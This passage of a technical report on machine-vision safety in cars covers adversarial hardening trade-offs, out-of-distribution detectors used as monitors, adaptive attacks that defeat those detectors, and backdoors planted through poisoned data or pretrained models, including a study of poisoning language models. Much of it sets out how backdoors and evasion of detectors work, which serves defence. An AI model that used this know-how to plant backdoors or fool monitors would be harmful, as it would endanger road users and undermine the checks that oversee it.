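The evidence on whether hardening a model against attacks also helps it in bad weather is mixed, and it is unfavorable for fog. A benefit in bad weather would justify some loss of accuracy even if nobody ever attacked the car.

Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4% right, while the three hardened ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The usual explanation is that hardened networks ignore fine detail, which attackers can easily change, and rely on broad shapes and contrasts, which fog washes out. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, so hardened networks handle them better.

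Hardening does raise average accuracy across the benchmark's distortions on CIFAR-10, from 73.5% for the standard network to 82.8% for one adversarially trained with the usual 8/255 limit. But AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinarily distorted images, reaches 89.1% and keeps 95.8% ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, hardening doesn't help even on average. A standard ResNet-50 scores 39.5% on distorted images, a larger adversarially trained network scores 36.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained with noise and other distortions scores 53.3% with no loss on clean images.

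A developer who wants a detector to be robust to weather should therefore train it for weather conditions. An average over many distortions is also a poor basis for approving a hardened detector, because it can hide a sharp drop in performance on one of them.

Lechner and colleagues found something similar in a driving simulation. They trained networks to steer a car using images from summer and winter, then counted how often it left the road in those seasons, in autumn and at night. Standard training gave the best driving in all four conditions. Networks hardened against stronger attacks could not drive safely even in summer and winter, and hardening worsened driving most in the conditions missing from the training data, especially autumn. These small networks dated from 2022 and had at most 7.7 million weights, so newer ones may do better. In the same study, hardening slightly raised the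 accuracy of a much larger vision transformer for recognising hand gestures on new images, from 85.9% to 88.9%, but smaller networks with standard training were still more accurate.

### When hardening reduces total misses

Suppose that hardening raises the share of ordinary stop signs the camera misses from 1% to 3%, and cuts the share of attacked signs it misses from 60% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the measurements above make them plausible. As with the invented figures for ISO/IEC TR 5469, hardening reduces total misses only above a certain share of attacked encounters. If it adds *c* to the ordinary miss rate and takes *b* off the miss rate under attack, that break-even share is

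p = c / (c + b).

Here *c* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.4, so more than about 4.8% of encounters would have to involve an attacked sign for hardening to reduce total misses. Real attacks are surely much rarer than that. If one encounter in 10,000 involved an attack, hardening would prevent 40 misses of attacked signs per million encounters and add about 20,000 misses of ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that self-driving cars will rarely meet adversarial signs, so a designer may well forgo robustness if it requires giving up accuracy.

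The result of applying the formula to the measured scores depends a lot on the method. Detection scores are not miss rates, so the last column is only a rough guide for the detectors.

| Example | Ordinary loss, points | Gain under attack, points | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 1.1 | 73.7 | 1.5% |
| People with patches | 0.8 | 40.3 | 1.9% |
| Road scenes, Lipschitz detector | 3.0 | 43.2 | 6.5% |
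| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.5 | 35.0 | 26% |
| Pascal VOC, adversarial training | 14.6 | 32.2 | 31% |

Even the best of these would not reduce the total number of misses, but there are good reasons not to weight every miss equally.

Most importantly, missing a sign in one image does not necessarily cause a crash. A car captures many images of a sign as it approaches. Suppose five of them are clear, and the car drives through only if it misses the sign in all five. If ordinary misses were independent, the standard network would fail once in 10 billion approaches and the hardened one about once in 40 million. A patch appears in every image, as on the airport's "No Entry" sign, so the failure rates under attack might remain near 60% and 20%. The break-even share would then fall from 4.8% to about one encounter in 17 million. But ordinary misses are not independent, since low sun or fog can last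 for the whole approach. The true break-even share therefore lies somewhere between these two figures, and a developer can't determine it from per-image miss rates alone.

Severity also matters because an attacker can pick the worst junction and wait for the worst moment. With one attack in 10,000 encounters, hardening would prevent as much harm as it causes if a miss under attack did about 500 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. Such a high ratio is more plausible because many ordinary misses happen on an empty road and harm nobody.

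Hardening can also be less useful than the test suggests, because attackers can choose which patches to use. Someone who owns a copy of the network can try patches in private and put up only one that works. The hardened network's 20% then no longer describes what happens on the road, where every patch in use is a successful one. Hardening still makes a working patch harder to find, which might reduce the number of attacks, but that effect is hard to quantify.

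The calculation also treats misses spread over a year the same as misses that happen together. Every car with the same network may fail at the same patched sign on the same afternoon. A hundred crashes in one city in a day would overwhelm hospitals and probably take the whole fleet off the road, so a car maker might reasonably accept somewhat more crashes overall to avoid such a cluster.

Defences outside the model can change the answer in either direction. Suppose the camera has to detect a person in a patterned coat instead of a sign, with the same miss rates, and a laser scanner is added. The coat's pattern doesn't affect the scanner, so suppose it catches 99% of the people the camera misses under attack. Snow impairs both sensors, so suppose the scanner catches only half of the ordinary misses. Hardening the camera now adds 1 percentage point to ordinary misses and removes 0.4 points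 under attack, so it would break even only if 71% of encounters were attacks. With such a scanner, engineers would do better to keep the more accurate, unhardened camera.

They could also run the standard and hardened networks side by side and have the car brake if either detects a person. The pair misses someone only when both networks do, so it misses at most 1% of ordinary pedestrians and at most 20% under attack, provided the 20% holds against an attacker who knows the design. This avoids the trade-off in misses but increases false alarms, because the car brakes for false detections by either network. An attacker could exploit this by making the standard network detect a pedestrian who isn't there, causing the car to brake hard, which is also dangerous on a motorway.

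## Tests of input detectors used as safety mechanisms

Developers can add a detector for manipulated or unfamiliar inputs and leave the network unchanged, which avoids the loss of some ordinary accuracy that comes with hardening it. When the detector raises an alarm, the system switches from the network to a fallback, such as slowing the car or asking the driver to take over. Detectors are useful for inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, although they raise many false alarms. They have performed poorly against attackers who know about them.

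### How detectors raise an alarm

Every detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The main families differ in where the score comes from:

- **Confidence and energy scores** use the network's own output.
- **Feature distance** uses the network's inner layers, which turn each image into a list of numbers called features. The score is the distance from the new image's features to those of the training images.
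- **Reconstruction error** measures how badly an autoencoder reproduces the image, as in some anomaly detectors for industrial plants.
- **Input transformation** runs the network again on a slightly blurred or noisy copy of the image. A large change in the answer triggers the alarm, on the theory that adversarial inputs are fragile.
- **Sensor agreement** compares the camera's result with a radar, a laser scanner or a map.

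Confidence is the simplest score but can mislead. A classifier gives each class a raw score *z* and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the confidence, and it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 give 99.95% confidence, and so do 5, −3 and −4. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ).

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second. Familiar images tend to produce high raw scores and therefore low energy, so the detector raises an alarm when the energy is too high.

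### Guidance on monitors and fallbacks

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes this arrangement as one of several architectures for a safety function. A monitor checks the AI component and switches to a back-up built without AI, which may perform worse but is safe. The back-up can be as simple as turning off the power. For a moving machine, the monitor also has to act while the machine can still reach a safe state.

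The monitor may itself use AI, in which case developers have to consider how independent it is of the component it monitors. According to ISO/IEC, simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, classifiers often "fail silently" by giving wrong answers with high confidence, and deep networks are so sensitive to small changes that it is hard to screen inputs reliably. The clause recommends considering which faults a monitor detects, how those faults show up at run time, how well the monitor performs, and what happens after an alarm.

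The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI used "as a safety mechanism". A learned detector with a safety requirement would therefore need its own training data, tests and safety argument. The draft's annex on development measures has entries on out-of-distribution data, calibrating confidence and monitoring several scores. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. So a car maker would probably have to justify its own figure for how much a detector must catch.

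*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) treats driving in surroundings too unlike the training data as a major hazard, and proposes that work under ISO 21448 should lead to a safety requirement for a detector. This would make detectors mandatory for snow and glare. The requirement would not cover adversarial patches, because ISO 21448 excludes attacks.

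### Diagnostic coverage of a detector

A safety engineer would want to credit the detector with diagnostic coverage, as for a memory check. If the network fails dangerously λ times per hour, the rate that remains is

λ × (1 − DC).

Engineers who use ISO 26262 commonly grade coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The table applies several coverage values to a network with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows how many dangerous failures a detector would have to catch in a test, without missing any, to demonstrate that coverage with 95% confidence.

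| Coverage | Remaining failures per hour | Failures to catch in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 29 |
| 95% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 59 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁷ | 299 |

A detector that catches 95% of the network's dangerous failures cuts the risk from them by a factor of 20, while one that catches 20% cuts it by only a fifth. The tests seem feasible, but they require dangerous failures that resemble those that will occur on the road.

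Researchers usually report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector flags, rather than its coverage. Suppose a detector flags 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar images, and the network gets 100 of the 1,000 dangerously wrong. If all 50 unflagged images are among those 100, the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images, but its coverage, the share of dangerous errors it flags, is only 50%.

This kind of overlap is plausible because the detector often depends on the network it monitors. Detectors based on confidence, energy or feature distance use values computed by that network, so a corrupted weight or a poisoned training set can affect both the network and the detector. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) found that the performance of such detectors rises almost linearly with that of the network they supervise. These detectors are therefore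 likely to perform worst on poorly performing networks, where they are needed most. An autoencoder has its own weights but receives the same image as the network. Only a comparison with another sensor or a map uses separate evidence.

An alarm also has to come in time and lead to a fallback that works. If the detector catches 95% of dangerous failures, 98% of those alarms are early enough, and the fallback works 99% of the time, coverage drops to about 92%.

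### False alarms

A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. If one dangerous failure occurs per 100,000 hours, the detector raises 36 million false alarms for each failure it might catch.

The fallback therefore has to be extremely safe. If the fallback is hard braking, and one unnecessary braking in 10 million causes a crash, the false alarms alone would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, more than the 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour that the detector was supposed to reduce.

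One remedy is to require three alarms in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about one in 28 hours if they were independent. But images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next two. The wait also delays a justified alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres.

A false alarm matters less when the fallback causes little disruption. For example, the landing aid can mark its guidance as invalid, and the pilot flies the approach by eye. A robot arm can stop safely, but workers would probably disable a detector that stopped it 360 times an hour.

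### Benchmarks with unfamiliar images

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested nearly 40 detection methods and combinations of them on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the standard test, a detector must reject images that belong to none of the network's categories. The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector must still accept familiar categories in unfamiliar conditions. This test was a significant challenge for every method.

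The second test, the full-spectrum test, is closer to real driving conditions. A stop sign covered in wet snow looks unlike most training images, but the network may still read it correctly, and an alarm would then be a nuisance. A detector that reacts to anything unusual would do well in the standard test but raise many needless alarms in winter. Even the full-spectrum test doesn't measure quite what a safety engineer needs, because the alarm should depend on whether the network is wrong.

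Benchmark thresholds also allow far too many false alarms for a car. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. At 10 images a second, rejecting the other 5% of familiar images would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour, so a method can rank high in such a benchmark and still be unusable in a vehicle. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark that takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, appears to use a threshold of this kind.

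### The SMIRK pedestrian braking study

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) tests a detector inside a complete braking system. The system, SMIRK, is an open-source demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

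The detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a person. The team had judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do almost nothing about sudden braking. To test the detector, they sent cubes, cones, pyramids and spheres across the road, as well as people. A separate team ran the final test on about 209,000 images of figures that the developers had not used in training.

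| Result within 80 m, unless stated | Network alone | With detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 | None set |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

The detector rejected every geometric shape, and without it the system would have exceeded its limit on false detections. But it also added nine missed pedestrians for every false detection it removed. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements. That is doubtful for the last row, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the results table applies a limit of 3%.

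All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them are listed under men in the breakdown by group. The only man in these images is a construction worker, whereas the training images showed people in casual and business clothes. The system missed this worker in 0.08% of images without the detector and in 3.8% with it. The autoencoder flagged an unfamiliar appearance, as intended, but road workers are among the people a car most needs to brake for.

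In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres or less from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52 to process each image, well within the 100 milliseconds between images.

Giving the autoencoder the whole image helped it recognise nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape on the road changed the error too little to notice. The team therefore gave it only the area around the detected object. It was still unreliable at close range, so they turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

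Borg and colleagues left attacks out of scope, but an attacker could exploit their design. The autoencoder runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it cannot catch the failure if a patterned coat makes the network miss the person. It may be worse if the network does detect someone in very unusual clothes, because the autoencoder may then reject the image and prevent the car from braking. An attacker could cause this with a sufficiently unusual jacket, without optimising its pattern.

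*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan for SMIRK that used the detector to guard against missed pedestrians instead. If an image was highly anomalous, the system would have treated the network's output as unreliable and prompted the driver to take over. This could cover an attack that makes the network miss a pedestrian. But SMIRK acts only in the last four seconds before a collision, which leaves a distracted driver little time to respond.

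### Detectors against adaptive attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) is the classic test of detectors under attack. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Some of their attackers were unaware of the detector, some knew everything about it, and some knew how the developer had trained it but did not have the trained detector itself.

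All ten detectors failed against attackers with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented 13 newer defences, including some detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table gives examples from both studies.

| Detector | Images | Attacks caught in simpler tests | Adaptive attacks caught |
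|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 98.5% | 0% |
| Second network trained to recognise attacks | Digits | 98% | 0% |
| Comparison of outputs with and without noise | Everyday objects | 71.4% | 0% |

With the first detector in place, a successful attack had to change the image only about 10% more than without it. Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. An attacker who trained a copy on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed against an unprotected network.

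Some detectors had learned only a quirk of the test images. One detected attacks on images of digits because the attacks changed pixels near the border, which are almost always black in that dataset. The difference disappeared on photographs of objects. A car maker could make the same mistake by testing a detector only on adversarial patches made with one printer or one published method.

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks of some kind, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke every defence they examined. They conclude that such attacks can't be automated, because each must be tailored to the defence. A certification assessor therefore can't establish coverage by running a fixed set of attacks, and a supplier's statement that a detector passed "adaptive tests" is weak evidence unless the assessor knows who designed the tests and how hard they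 tried to defeat the detector.

These results are old and come from small images with faint digital changes, so they don't directly measure how well a detector would handle a patch on a stop sign. The situation has not changed much since, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It finds no defence that is scalable, provable and robust enough in practice for deployed systems that process images and text.

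### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a theoretical reason for these failures, proving that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. This holds even though detection seems easier, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer.

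Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε. For a normal image *x*, it gives the right label, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Now an attacker alters *x* by at most ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If there is no alarm, the label is right.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that causes no alarm, and uses that image's label.

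The search must succeed because the original *x* is within ε/2 and causes no alarm. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label is also right. The classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this search on a real network because there are far too many images to check, but the theorem is still useful for judging whether a claim is plausible. One detector reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75%, counting alarms as successes, against alterations of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against alterations of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a similar breakthrough that their developers had not claimed. The developers had much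 more likely tested their detectors against weak attacks.

An assessor could use the same check today. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.7% at a limit of 8/255. A supplier who claims a higher robust accuracy for a detector at 16/255 is implicitly claiming to beat that classifier, and should have to explain how.

The proof does not rule out that unlimited computing time could make classifiers more robust. Tramèr sees little sign of this, but if it were true, a strong detector would be less surprising. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, and the usual way of measuring patches, by their area, is not one. The theorem therefore does not show how hard it is to detect a sticker on a stop sign.

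The theorem also leaves detectors an advantage, since they can tolerate alterations twice as large as classifiers can. Certified methods come close to this in practice. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. These figures are proven, unlike the claims above, but they are far below the 60% band. An alarm also counts as a success only if the fallback is safe.

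### Partial credit against an attacker

Coverage measured on known inputs can't be assumed to hold against an attacker. A memory check with 99% coverage keeps that coverage in service because memory cells don't choose to fail in the ways the check misses. An attacker can test patterns in private, as they could against a hardened network, and use only one that the detector misses.

The mistake is easy to make if a single coverage figure applies to all failures. Suppose that, of the 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 9 × 10⁻⁶ come from unfamiliar conditions and 10⁻⁶ from attacks. A detector with 95% coverage of everything would leave 5 × 10⁻⁷. If it catches 95% of the first kind and no attacks, what remains is

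0.05 × 9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.45 × 10⁻⁶,

nearly three times as much, and attacks cause more than two-thirds of it. The split is invented.

A detector may still deserve partial credit. For snow, glare and other accidental causes, it deserves credit for the coverage it shows in representative tests, minus the harm from false alarms. Many real attackers are also not adaptive. The phishing sites in NIST's example used cropping and blurring, and a person who copies an old pattern from the internet may not know that the car has a detector. Analysts could fairly count the detector in the TARA as extra effort for the attacker, but only until someone publishes a pattern that fools both the network and the detector.

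Sensor agreement has the strongest case for numerical credit, because engineers can measure its coverage without predicting how an attacker will interfere with the camera. They can simulate a successful attack by setting the camera's output to "no stop sign" or "no pedestrian", then count how often the map or the laser scanner triggers the fallback in time. The result holds for any attack that affects only the camera, including attacks not yet invented. Engineers would need a separate analysis for attacks that also interfere with the map or laser scanner. They would also have to count false alarms, since a laser scanner will report many objects that the camera correctly ignores.

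## Poisoned training data and compromised pretrained models

An attacker who can change a network's training data or weights can create a weakness and choose its trigger before the car goes on sale. This differs from putting a patch on a stop sign, which requires finding a weakness in a network that its developer trained honestly. Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with the braking camera's network because its data and weights pass through several companies before reaching the car.

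### From data collection to updates

The pretrained model that a vision developer fine-tunes is usually a *backbone*, the layers that turn an image into features. The last column of the table is a rough guide because companies divide the work differently.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Who checks it now |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Recorded images, or the scene in front of the recording car | Data team, for coverage of roads and weather |
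| Labelling by a contractor | Boxes and labels on chosen images | Data team, by sampling |
| Public dataset | Images behind the dataset's web links | Often nobody |
| Pretrained backbone | Weights | IT security, for the source of the file |
| Fine-tuning | Training program, settings or random numbers | IT security, for access to the servers |
| Conversion for the vehicle computer | Weights, as a tool rounds or removes them | Functional safety, as a question of tool confidence |
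| Update | The whole network | Vehicle cybersecurity, through signatures |

A contractor with a valid account could upload a few deliberately false labels without being caught, because security staff rarely look at images and the people who review the images assume that errors are honest mistakes.

### Backdoors in traffic sign and lane networks

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a dataset of 8,612 US traffic sign images, added copies of stop sign images with a small sticker on the sign, labelled these copies as speed limits, and trained a detector on the result. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned images. It also misclassified a real stop sign with a yellow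 Post-it note, with 95% confidence.

In the attack that used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that is not visible in the averages. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed it, but only with a clean network for comparison.

Gu and colleagues then simulated a customer who downloads the network and retrains its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, slightly more than a network without the backdoor. On signs with the sticker, it classified only 61.6% correctly, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The backdoor therefore survived retraining in a weak form. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the attacker could still choose which sign the network predicts.

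In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker is a labelling contractor. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one standing and one lying down, at a particular place beside the lane. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images, trained four kinds of lane detector, and measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane.

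With the cones in view, networks trained on clean data were off by 0.8° to 3.1°. Twenty poisoned images raised the error to between 15.8° and 24.6°, and 100 raised it only a little further. Errors on ordinary images hardly changed. Each test used only 50 images with the trigger, but when the attack was also tried on two real vehicles, one turned the wrong way and hit roadside trees.

A careful reviewer could spot those false labels. In a second version of the attack, the labels match the full-size images. Training programs usually shrink images first, so the attacker prepares an image that looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different scene, with cones, after shrinking. Reviewers who look at the original files will find nothing wrong. They would be more likely to notice the change if they checked each image in the form the network receives.

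The trigger need not be a precise object. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that responds to mud spots of various shapes on the road or the lens. Ordinary dirt might set off such a backdoor with no attacker nearby, and an accident investigator would probably blame the dirty lens.

### Object detectors are harder to poison

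Poisoned data alone works less reliably on object detectors like the braking camera's. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who can only alter the training data with attackers who also control the training program. The table gives the share of trigger-bearing traffic signs that each detector missed.

| Detector | Poisoned data only | Control of training | Control of training, real signs |
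|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 28% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 93% | 66% |

Poisoning more of the images did not make the data-only attacks effective without badly reducing ordinary accuracy. However, one variant reached 94% on DINO, so poisoned data is still a threat.

Attacks that swap one label for another had a similar weakness. After data poisoning, Faster R-CNN gave the attacker's label to 96% of the triggered signs but still reported the true label on 86% of them. A car that obeys the stricter of two detected signs would have stopped at those 86%. When the attacker controlled training, the model reported the true label on only 4% of the triggered signs.

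For an object detector, the company that runs the training is a greater concern than the company that labels the bounding boxes. Dunnett and colleagues consider an attacker who controls training realistic because developers often rent computing services or start from other people's pretrained weights.

Triggers are also becoming harder to guess. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes one that works only on a particular kind of object, such as the rear of a red car. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses interactions among several objects as the trigger and reports success rates above 95%. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video, making it omit a rider from its predictions. A test team could drive for years without encountering the combination of conditions that activates such a trigger.

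### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning a downloaded backbone can overwrite a backdoor in it, which has long given developers some protection. One earlier attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim retrained every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) describes a way around this protection.

The attacker first trains several copies of the backbone on data like the victim's and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the backbone on the victim's task and the backdoor together, so that both depend on the same features. Before releasing the backbone, the attacker runs a last round of training to suppress the backdoor. When the victim fine-tunes the backbone on clean data, the backdoor returns.

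In the main test, the victim fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common backbone, to classify satellite photographs. The trigger worked on only 0.01% of images before fine-tuning, so a customer who tested the backbone on delivery would have found almost no sign of the attack. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked on 87% of images, while accuracy on images without the trigger reached 93%.

The attacker must guess the victim's task fairly well. An attack prepared for photographs of house numbers worked on only 0.04% of images when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. A company that sells backbones to car makers could easily guess that they will be used to detect pedestrians and stop signs. However, Jin and colleagues tested classifiers and used no driving data, and Dunnett's results suggest that a detector might be harder to compromise.

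### The price of poisoning a public dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

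The buyer controls only the pictures, since the captions are fixed in the list, but that is enough for some kinds of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size when they wrote.

The share of poisoned data may also matter less than the number of samples, at least for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 did not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

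*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is a simple target and that these models were much smaller than the leading ones. Applying the result to a braking camera is much more speculative, because Souly and colleagues tested no vision models. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened a related backdoor, and some detectors in Dunnett's experiments resisted data poisoning even when every training image was poisoned. The figure of 250 therefore does not indicate how many images an attacker would need, but a car maker should still not assume that a larger dataset dilutes the threat.

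### What a random audit finds

Suppose an attacker has poisoned *k* of *N* images, and reviewers check *n* images at random. The chance that they see at least one poisoned image is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

If 100 images in a dataset of a million are poisoned, a random audit of 5,000 has a 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would take an audit of roughly 29,500 images. If the dataset grows to ten million images while the attacker still needs to poison only 100, the audit of 5,000 has a 5% chance.

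These figures assume that a reviewer who sees a poisoned image recognises it. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, the 39% also drops to about 5%, and for images like those in the second lane attack it could be close to zero. Ordinary labelling mistakes make recognition harder still. If contractors get 1% of labels wrong, the audit will find about 50 such mistakes and, on average, half a poisoned image. Reviewers would correct a poisoned image's label as just another mistake, without suspecting an attack.

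Good records of where images came from make an audit much more likely to include a poisoned one. If all 100 poisoned images came from one contractor who labelled 50,000, an audit of 5,000 from that batch would almost certainly include at least one. Sampling separately from each contractor, each recording trip and each upload date is therefore better than sampling from the whole dataset, since an attacker often has access to only one of them.

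### A backdoor that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a harder limit on testing the finished network. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

A dishonest supplier can build a signature check into the network. The check reads an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the least significant digits of the pixel values. If those digits contain a valid signature, the network gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the network without the check. Running more tests doesn't help, because a tester who found an input on which the two networks differ would have forged a signature, which nobody can do in a reasonable time if the signature scheme is secure.

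This construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who test inputs and outputs. Someone who studied the weights might find the signature check. For two simple kinds of learning, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. In both cases, the supplier uses the agreed program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to neural networks that the supplier has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can read how they work, though a car maker could reasonably refuse to buy such a network.

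To use the backdoor in the proof against a camera, an attacker would need access to the image stream, because a signature in the last digits of the pixel values would not survive printing, changing light and sensor noise. Authentication can protect that stream. The proof does not show that a backdoor triggered by a sticker is undetectable, but it does mean that a supplier cannot argue that a network has no backdoor because it passed every test.

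The most direct remedy is to check the training instead of the network. A supplier can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, with random numbers that the customer supplied. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also suits customers who rent computing power better than those who pay for the supplier's expertise, because the latter have no agreed program to check against.

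### Unchanged files and sound files

A *hash* is a short number computed from a file. With a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly alter the file and keep the same number. A digital signature on the hash also shows who vouched for the file. These tools work well against tampering in transit. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every image, a picture replaced on a hijacked website fails the check. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have since adopted such checks, but the checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures.

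A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If a contractor poisons a dataset and then signs it, every later check will succeed.

Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined a popular collection of pretrained models and found 22 entries with no hash. For another model, the published hash did not match the file. Users had given that model 49 stars and written 24 comments, none about the mismatch.

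Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a developer opens the file, and security companies have found ordinary malware in such files on public model hubs. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

A signature also covers only one version of a file. The weights change when the car maker fine-tunes the backbone and again when a tool converts the network for the vehicle computer, so the supplier's signature matches neither new file. To trace the network in the car back to the supplier's backbone, the car maker needs a *provenance record*, a signed note for each step that lists the input files, program, settings and result.

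A *bill of materials* for AI gathers this information into a list of datasets, pretrained models and tools, with versions and hashes. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, the car maker can use the list to find out within hours which of its networks were trained on it, though the list cannot reveal the poisoning itself. Few developers keep records this good. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) found that the common templates for documenting models and datasets leave out security, and cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had even a basic description. Appel proposes adding a security section to the templates.

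Access control and a protected zone around the training server both limit who can change the data and weights. Neither stops a contractor who is authorized to change the labels from falsifying them. To detect this, a car maker could have two contractors label some of the same images and investigate any disagreements. This would expose false labels, but not poisoned images whose labels look right.

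### Scanning, pruning and retraining

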